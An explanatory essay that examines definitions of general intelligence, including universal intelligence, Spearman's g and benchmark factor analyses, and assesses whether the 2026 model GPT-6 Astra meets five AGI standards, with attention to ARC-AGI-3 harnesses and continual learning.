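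Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. On an intelligence test, 58 would be marked wrong, though it fits the first four numbers just as well as 10 does.

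The measure ranks narrow systems sensibly. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments, so its total is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it can exploit some regularity in most environments.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and, more seriously, because no general method can compute K. Finding a 500-bit program that describes chess proves that K is at most 500. Proving that no shorter program describes it requires knowing what every shorter program eventually outputs. Some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. A practical test can only estimate Υ from a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter say they offer a definition,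 not a test, and compare it to the definition of a random sequence, which also requires more than any finite set of checks can establish.

The choice of weights can be challenged. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter reply that switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable machine. But even a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, so the measure is more reliable for comparing very different agents, such as Deep Blue and a general learner, than agents with similar scores.

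Goldfeder and colleagues list this definition among the infeasible ones, because no finite system could do very well across all computable environments. That would be a fair objection to making a perfect score the goal of AI research, but the definition can still be useful as a scale even if no system reaches the top.

No one knows how humans would score. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person's universal intelligence might be no higher than that of some learning algorithms. If so, universal intelligence and general intelligence are different, as Hassabis said, because a person could do poorly in most simple computable environments and still be able to learn medicine, plumbing and Portuguese.

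### Spearman's g

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to g, a single quantity that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. He used it to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated.

A correlation of 0 means that scores on two tests are unrelated in this respect, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Factor analysis looks for the single score that best accounts for such correlations, and reports how much of the variation in test results it captures. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, then in the simplest version the share is:

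share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of tests in a set of ten correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the variance in scores. Krakauer puts the usual range for humans at 40–60%.

The pattern is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. It has been found across many cultures and test batteries, and in dogs, orangutans and mice. Versions of g from different batteries correlate at above 0.95, and g also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

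Researchers dispute whether g causes the scores or only summarises them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, a later defender, linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain, and other researchers have identified it with a particular brain network. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that g could arise with no such cause. Suppose the mind contained 100 small, unrelated skills, people varied at random in each, and every test drew on a random 50 of them. Two tests would share about 25 skills, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5, close to the real figure. Factor analysis would find a strong g in these people's scores, though none of them would have a general ability.

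A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help each other grow, as when reading improves vocabulary and vice versa. Its supporters, like Thomson's, accept g as a summary but not as a cause. Both sides can explain the high correlations between test batteries, as well as the tests' success at prediction, so neither finding shows which side is right.

The bigger limitation for the argument about AGI is that g describes differences between individuals. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no g, however broad those abilities were. A strong g also doesn't require breadth. If twenty chess programs, ranging from very weak to very strong, took separate tests on openings, tactics and endgames, the better programs would do better on all three. One factor would account for most of the variation, but none of the programs could do anything except play chess.

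### The general factor in language models

Krakauer ran this kind of analysis on language models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests. He gathered scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and hard science questions (GPQA Diamond). Across those 19, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

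That looks far stronger than human g, but using fewer tests raises the figure. Five human tests that correlate at 0.5 would give 60%, while ten would give 55%. Larger samples of models give lower numbers than Krakauer's. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Because they used a different method, the better figure to compare with Krakauer's 90% is about 75%, which the formula above gives for their average correlation of 0.73. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

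Release dates could produce such correlations without any shared ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, later language models tend to be better at everything than earlier ones. Krakauer checked this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and using only how far each model scored above or below the line. The factor fell from 90% to 77%, but every correlation stayed positive. So release dates explain some of the pattern but probably not most of it, although a straight line won't remove every effect of time.

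Shared training data is harder to rule out. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. A company that gathers more of it, or filters it better, will improve its model's performance in law, history and medicine together, even if the model learns each subject separately. Greater spending, for example on larger models, could do the same. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, tended to have higher general scores, with a correlation of 0.54. Many models in public collections are also modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models down to 591 to reduce this problem, but their last filter compared names and sizes, which only roughly indicate whether one model was derived from another. A more informative test than any of these correlations would be to train a model further on one subject and see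 whether it improves at unrelated ones.

### Did the factor weaken?

Krakauer's title refers to a rise and fall. He split the models into four periods and repeated the analysis in each, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

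The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as specialisation. In his view, every company had followed the same approach of training bigger networks on more text, and then they began to diverge.

The 64% is weak evidence, because four models with unrelated scores on four benchmarks would still show a first factor of about 60% on average. With so few models, the scores always line up to some extent by chance. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. He has a stronger comparison on the five-benchmark battery, where the first factor fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. But that fall came before the reasoning models, and he doesn't test whether seven models are enough to distinguish the two figures.

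The factor could also weaken simply because benchmarks become saturated, which Krakauer defines as scores passing about 90%. As more of the best models reach that level, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. Similarly, height and scoring are only loosely related among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

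Krakauer's second argument for specialisation is that after he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to his factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a positive score on one benchmark requires a negative score on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The particular pairings he found, such as competition mathematics with hard science, may still be meaningful, but the average isn't evidence of a trade-off.

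### Ability or achievement

In their study of 591 language models, Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and wrote that whether it reflects intelligence or achievement is still undetermined. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier argued that the models might show only "artificial achievement", meaning skill that comes from training on similar material, whereas a test of intelligence needs novel problems. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that language models show achievement and not intelligence, which is a stronger claim than they made.

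Their data couldn't have settled the question. The 12 tests drew heavily on school and professional knowledge, none tested spatial reasoning or short-term memory, and the measures of reasoning about unfamiliar problems were, by their own account, only acceptable. The psychologist Douglas Detterman had proposed a stricter test in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new set of IQ tests, and the machine would take them without its programmers adding data or algorithms for the purpose. Strong results on such tests would be evidence of more than achievement, unlike a high correlation between scores on familiar exams.

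### The sense that survives

LeCun is right that nothing can be good at every possible problem, and better machines won't change that. Generality in the Turing-machine sense exists, but ordinary laptops already have it. Universal intelligence is a coherent idea and a matter of degree, though nobody can measure it exactly or say how humans would score. The g factor is a real pattern in human test scores, whatever causes it, and language models show a similar pattern. Neither pattern shows how wide a range of tasks an individual person or model can learn.

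None of these objections rules out general intelligence in the ordinary sense of a broad ability to learn and solve problems. An all-terrain vehicle doesn't have to be able to drive along the sea floor, and a mind can likewise be general over the tasks that people care about without covering every computable one. Humans plainly have this ability. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", but they object to calling this ability general.

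Anyone who keeps using the word "general" has to state the range of tasks and the level of skill they mean. But if humans don't count as general because computers beat them at chess, no machine will ever count either, and a person who adopts that standard can say "this isn't AGI" about any system without examining it.

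## Deciding whether a current system has general intelligence

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that can also operate a computer. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Four days later Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

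Neither man said what range of tasks or what level of skill he had in mind. A week after the release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) similarly objected that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. The society lists many tests that researchers have proposed, none of which is generally accepted. They include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation, and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

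The society also judges one system at a time. Within days of these claims, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But an internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra only helped put it into a form that a computer could check. If one system can prove theorems and another can run a spreadsheet, it doesn't follow that any single system can do both.

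Five standards cover most of what people mean by AGI, and Astra does very differently on them.

### Open-ended breadth

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived because the chatbots of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that the set of things a user can ask of such a model "becomes open-ended". Unlike a chess engine, which takes one kind of request, a chatbot takes any request that someone can put into words, and it can use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

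Astra meets this standard easily. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design. Astra also scored 0.84 out of 1 at transcribing printed string quartets, compared with 0.19 for OpenAI's previous model. Its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first in tests of building interactive 3D scenes and planning a robot's actions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

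The standard is too low to settle an argument about September 2026. If ChatGPT met it in 2023, AGI didn't arrive with Astra. Breadth doesn't distinguish Astra from its contemporaries either. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many different tests, while OpenAI's previous model scores 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7.

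A system can accept an open-ended range of requests without succeeding at all of them. Someone who agrees to fix a boiler, draft a will and set a broken arm has shown a kind of breadth, but most people would want to see the results before judging that person capable of all three.

### Breadth and level together

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades breadth and performance separately. A system is general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level then depends on how well it performs compared with people. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult on most tasks. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms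 everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI".

Astra is at least at that level. It is much harder to say whether it is a competent AGI, because most of its published scores are percentages of tasks solved, and the framework uses percentiles of people. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Either figure could be above or below the median office worker's score. Finding out would require giving office workers the same tests.

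Someone would also have to choose the tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a system's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from some environment. Suppose a system gets 90% on writing tasks and 10% on household tasks. The same system would average 74% if four-fifths of the tasks involved writing and the rest were household tasks, but 26% if those proportions were reversed.

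Dhar and colleagues also try to measure breadth without relying on the average alone. They line up tasks by difficulty, h, and write ψ(h) for the system's success rate at each difficulty. The spread of its successes is then

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, and generality is 1/S. The idea is that a general system should succeed up to some difficulty and then tail off, without failing at easy things while managing hard ones. That seems like a sensible thing to want. Unfortunately, the formula as written penalises ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has S² = 1/12 and a generality of about 3.5. If it improves until it solves everything up to difficulty 2, S² rises to 8/12 and its generality falls to about 1.2, though it can still do everything it could do before. Breadth and level are easy to separate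 in words and surprisingly hard to separate in a number.

### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind language models, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of claims about those models, so the definition has support from people who disagree about much else.

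"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of human mental tests. The paper scores a system on ten broad areas, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Each area contains small, specific tasks, such as saying whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or recalling the gist of a film.

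| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

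These scores predate Astra, which would surely do better than GPT-5. One reasoning task is to work out an unstated rule from feedback, and Astra's results on puzzle games show that it is very good at this. It also found every hidden item in OpenAI's tests on texts of up to about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is relevant to working memory. But retrieval includes not making things up, and Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark was still 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Long-term storage alone could keep Astra below 100%, since a system with no marks for that and full marks everywhere else would get 90%.

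This standard gives the most informative profile of strengths and weaknesses of the five, but 100% is hard to defend as a pass mark. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, took a degree and wrote a dozen books, yet she would have lost most of the 20 points for vision and hearing. She obviously had general intelligence, so a full score isn't necessary for it. The equal weights are also odd, because the area that includes reaction times and moving a mouse pointer counts for as much as mathematics. And a system with nine points in every area gets the same total as one with full marks in nine areas and no ability to form a lasting memory, though an employer would soon notice that the second system couldn't remember the previous day's work.

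### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet's standard concerns how a system comes by its skills. With the weights and technical terms removed, the formula in his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, says roughly this, for a fixed level of skill:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience) ]

The score is the difficulty of generalising divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already met, prior knowledge is what the learner brings to the task, and experience is the practice it gets. In made-up units, a learner who masters a task of difficulty 10 with 5 units of prior knowledge and 5 of practice scores 10/10, or 1. One who needed 95 units of prior knowledge and the same practice scores 10/100, or 0.1, because it already knew most of what the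 task required.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Nobody knows how to measure the prior knowledge in a language model trained on much of the internet, so the foundation tries to design tests where that knowledge doesn't help. Its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

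AI systems did poorly on those tests for years and then improved quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for a model that OpenAI had trained partly on the public puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. By late 2026 the best models scored above 95% on both benchmarks. Some of that improvement may not come from reasoning about new puzzles. The technical report for the third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using the benchmark's own number code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, and ARC Prize believes that something like this had happened, intentionally or not.

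### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

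The designers allowed only the sort of knowledge that people acquire very early: objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that a million random moves wouldn't beat the later levels, and that no two games were so alike that one short program could solve both.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. Thinking doesn't count as a move, however long it takes. To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

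The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Most people don't solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get.

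At launch, every leading AI system scored below 1%. The foundation reviewed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and found that the models often identified what a move did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus identified that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but not that it should turn the bucket towards the target before pouring. In another, it beat the first level in 37 moves despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing, and Opus did not get past it. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

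Between March and November, the scores looked like this:

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems at launch | March | below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard-harness figures for the last two models and the best result on that harness, 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the 100% figure.

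With OpenAI's adapter and the most reasoning time, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a shorthand it invented as it played, recording where each object was, what each control did and which moves to make next. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that solved the games to need many more moves than people, but acknowledged that this was wrong for the best models. Once these models work out the rules, they play about as efficiently as people.

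### Two harnesses, two scores

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what each harness keeps available to the model between moves. In July, OpenAI's engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but when the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

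OpenAI's setup keeps the model's reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long (called compaction). These two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize's adapter for Astra does the same two things. With the adapter, Astra's score barely depended on how much it reasoned, ranging from 96.7% with reasoning off to 99.9%, while on the standard harness it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the improvement at that setting presumably came mostly from how the adapter handled the game's history.

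ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the adapter to see how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's rule that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not. The adapter is fair under this rule.

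The adapter score is better for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers didn't forget their thoughts between moves, but it is misleading for comparing Astra with earlier models. Many reports, including TNW's at first, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement in two months.

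Other harnesses have produced even larger jumps. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card, that scored 75.56% on a competition leaderboard. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. The network isn't trained on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in its current input or those files. The competition used a different selection of games from the official scores, but small open models usually get a few per cent on the official test, so the files and the rest of the harness probably matter a lot. These results are weak evidence of AGI if the term means the network alone, but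 they count in full if it means a working system, since people also use aids such as paper for arithmetic.

### Why ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it wouldn't prove AGI. When Astra saturated it, the foundation called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for AGI was lacking. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Running a school or nursing a patient has none of these features. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI".

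Chollet's own formula gives a further reason, because ARC-AGI-3 counts moves within a game but not the experience a model had before the game began. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would learn much better than a person while reading far less. That standard is so high that people would fail it too. The design of the games limits how much prior reading can help, but outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to see how many similar games Astra had encountered.

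The result does show that a machine can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar puzzle game, and do so in fewer moves than most people. In the spring, a key argument against AGI in the technical report was that the latest models showed "limited ability to cover novel domains". Sceptics who still make that argument now need evidence from outside puzzle games.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter sets the test as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which Astra's announcement didn't measure. The news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI did report 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those are the best scores in OpenAI's table, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most work. Tests on real jobs are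 a better guide than either benchmark.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a hidden value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and it leaves out much of care and ethical judgement. She is right that this makes it a strange definition of intelligence. It could still be a good definition of something important, just as Gubrud's concern with replacing soldiers and miners was important.

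The word "most" is a bigger practical problem. Imagine an economy with 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $60,000 each. A machine that outperformed every office worker but couldn't do manual work would cover 40% of the workers and 57% of the wages, so it would be AGI only if "most" were measured by wages.

The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve. Companies once employed rooms full of people to do arithmetic. Calculators do it better, so hardly anyone is paid to do it now, and it has dropped off the list. A machine could take over jobs for decades without ever outperforming humans at most of the work they were still paid to do. OpenAI's charter could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs as of a particular year, but it doesn't.

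### Moving the goalposts

Sceptics are often accused of inventing a harder test whenever a machine passes one, and there is some history behind this. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance, whether in chess, Go or conversation.

Dropping a test after a machine passes it can be reasonable. Many people once thought that winning at chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue won but could do nothing else, which showed that they were wrong, so dropping the test corrected a mistake. But someone who says in advance what would count as AGI, sees a machine do it, and then asks for more is moving the goalposts. Checking what the person said before the result can distinguish the two cases.

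By that check, ARC Prize didn't move the goalposts in September. Its definition of AGI and its warning about saturation both predate Astra, and its technical report described the gap it measures as "definitionally a moving target". It also kept its December 2024 promise to run its grand prize until an efficient open-source system reached 85%. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition, Faisal reports, and the final grand prize for that benchmark was unlocked.

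Results on ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to interpret. ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas. Untrained people could solve every earlier game or puzzle in the series. If ordinary people fail ARC-AGI-4, a machine's failure won't show that it falls short of the human level, and ARC Prize will have raised its standard without changing its definition of AGI.

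Marcus also committed himself to a set of tasks before seeing what Astra could do. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI that did at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), posted on launch day, he calls Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result impressive, denies that it proves AGI and asks for someone to try Astra on the ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had done any of them, but this was what one well-informed critic had heard by launch day, not a test result.

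The complaint applies more strongly to people who count only the failures. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous" and presented it as a reason to temper enthusiasm about its other results. Anyone who treated that score as evidence against general intelligence must also accept Astra's score as evidence for it.

They needn't give the two equal weight. Suppose a system with general intelligence would pass the test 95% of the time, and one without it 30% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 0.95/0.30, or about 3. A failure divides them by 0.70/0.05, which is 14. Someone who starts at 20% should go to about 44% after a pass and below 2% after a failure. These percentages are invented, but for any such test it is inconsistent to learn a lot from a failure and nothing at all from a pass. (The July score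 was also worse evidence than it seemed, since the harness was responsible for much of it.)

Enthusiasts can also change the standard for AGI, by lowering it. OpenAI's charter has for years defined AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. When Brockman announced the AGI era, he didn't try to show that Astra meets that definition, and instead cited its score on a set of puzzle games and its speed with spreadsheets and web forms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has lately called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although the term is central to the company's charter. Walsh confidently predicted that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure would be weak evidence that Astra lacks general intelligence, since plenty of adults can't do things that an eight-year-old finds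 trivial, such as speaking that child's first language.

### Verdicts by standard

Brockman's claim that Astra is AGI at the human level was right by the loosest of the five standards, but by that standard he would also have been right in 2023. By the other four, the claim was unproven when he made it and still is, even with GPT-6.2 Astra's extra points on ARC-AGI-3.

| Standard | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Evidence | Main weakness |
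|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended breadth | Yes, as did the chatbots of 2023 | Useful results in fields from mathematics to sheet music | Sets no level of skill |
| Breadth and level together | Yes at the "emerging" level, unproven at "competent" | Few scores that compare it with skilled adults | Needs an agreed sample of tasks |
| A well-educated adult | Probably not | GPT-5 had 57%, with nothing for storing long-term memories | Demands full marks, which some intelligent people wouldn't get |
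| Efficiency in learning new skills | Yes for small puzzle games, unproven for "any skill" | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with the adapter | Leaves out what the model learned in training |
| Most economically valuable work | Not shown | No GDPval result, and 41.4% on AutomationBench | "Most" and "valuable" have no fixed meaning |

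## Identifying what current systems lack

A sceptic who wants a stronger verdict than "unproven" has to name an ability that systems like GPT-6 Astra lack, and say what result would show that a system had acquired it. There are serious arguments for five candidates: continual learning, learning from little experience, coping with the physical world, judging work that nobody can check quickly, and originality.

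Some of these may be things that humans happen to do but that intelligence doesn't require. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it couldn't learn and use skills across some non-trivial class of domains. This test is useful because humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, so we can easily mistake our habits for requirements. For example, all humans sleep, but nobody thinks an AGI would have to.

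Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements and concludes that no single advance in design could produce AGI, because progress on one kind of requirement isn't in itself progress on another. That doesn't follow, because one change can improve several unrelated abilities at once, as larger training runs did for translation, arithmetic and programming. The test can still be used without the list of requirements.

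How long a gap lasts also depends on what would close it. More training of the present kind mostly requires money, and better software around the model requires engineering. A gap that needs a new method could last anywhere from one year to fifty.

### Continual learning

Most people are better at a job after six months than in their first week. Continual learning similarly means that a machine makes lasting improvements from experience after deployment, without losing earlier skills.

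Yarrow's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", uses AlphaStar as its main example. This DeepMind program reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, but its win rate there eventually stopped rising. Some leading players suspect that this was because the league has only 200 members in each region, so the same people kept playing AlphaStar and worked out how to beat it, while AlphaStar learned nothing about them. Yarrow admits that this is anecdotal, but it illustrates the problem with frozen skills well. Yarrow predicts from it that AlphaStar would have the advantage over five games in one sitting, but that the human would have it over a hundred games in a month.

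A language model could learn on the job in two ways, by using new information in its context, which is the text it receives as input, or by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network that store what it learned in training. The weights normally stay fixed after release. If a user mentions that her dog is called Biscuit, the model can use the name later because the conversation so far is part of its context. If the software running the model deletes that text, the model can no longer use the name.

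| Method | What changes | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Nothing after release | Whatever the model learned in training | Misses everything since |
| Notes in context | The text that the model receives | Facts, plans and rules that fit into words | Limited room, and some skills are hard to write down |
| Updated weights | The numbers in the network | Skills and habits, with nothing to reread | New learning can damage old skills |

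Training a model on something new can damage its old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a toy model with two weights, a and b, that takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs a × x + b × y. If both weights are 1, the model correctly gives 2 for (1, 1). If it then has to learn to give 3 for (1, 0), ordinary training raises a to 3 but leaves b alone, because b is multiplied by 0 and didn't contribute to the error. The new answer is right, but the model now gives 4 for (1, 1). The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would get both answers right, and training would find them if it included the old example alongside the new one. For a network trained on trillions of words, developers have to choose which old examples to include and pay for the extra training.

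The 2026 systems described so far rely on notes, as Astra and Frieder's small model did in the puzzle games. Developers update the weights, but usually between releases and for all users at once. A model that misunderstands one company's filing system in March will probably still misunderstand it in June, unless someone writes the system down for it.

Notes can hold a lot of information. Astra could search half a million tokens, or around 375,000 words, which is nearly four weeks of reading and listening for an office worker who takes in 20,000 words a day. After that, the harness has to summarise or search the record, and a good summary depends on knowing what will matter later.

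Models have also become better at using what they learn during a long task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models direct machine-learning experiments for up to five days, with 40 hours of computing time. After the first 30 hours of computing, 21% of runs by GPT-5, a 2025 model, still improved their result, compared with 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1. But these improvements happened within a single project, and what a system learned in one run did not help it in the next.

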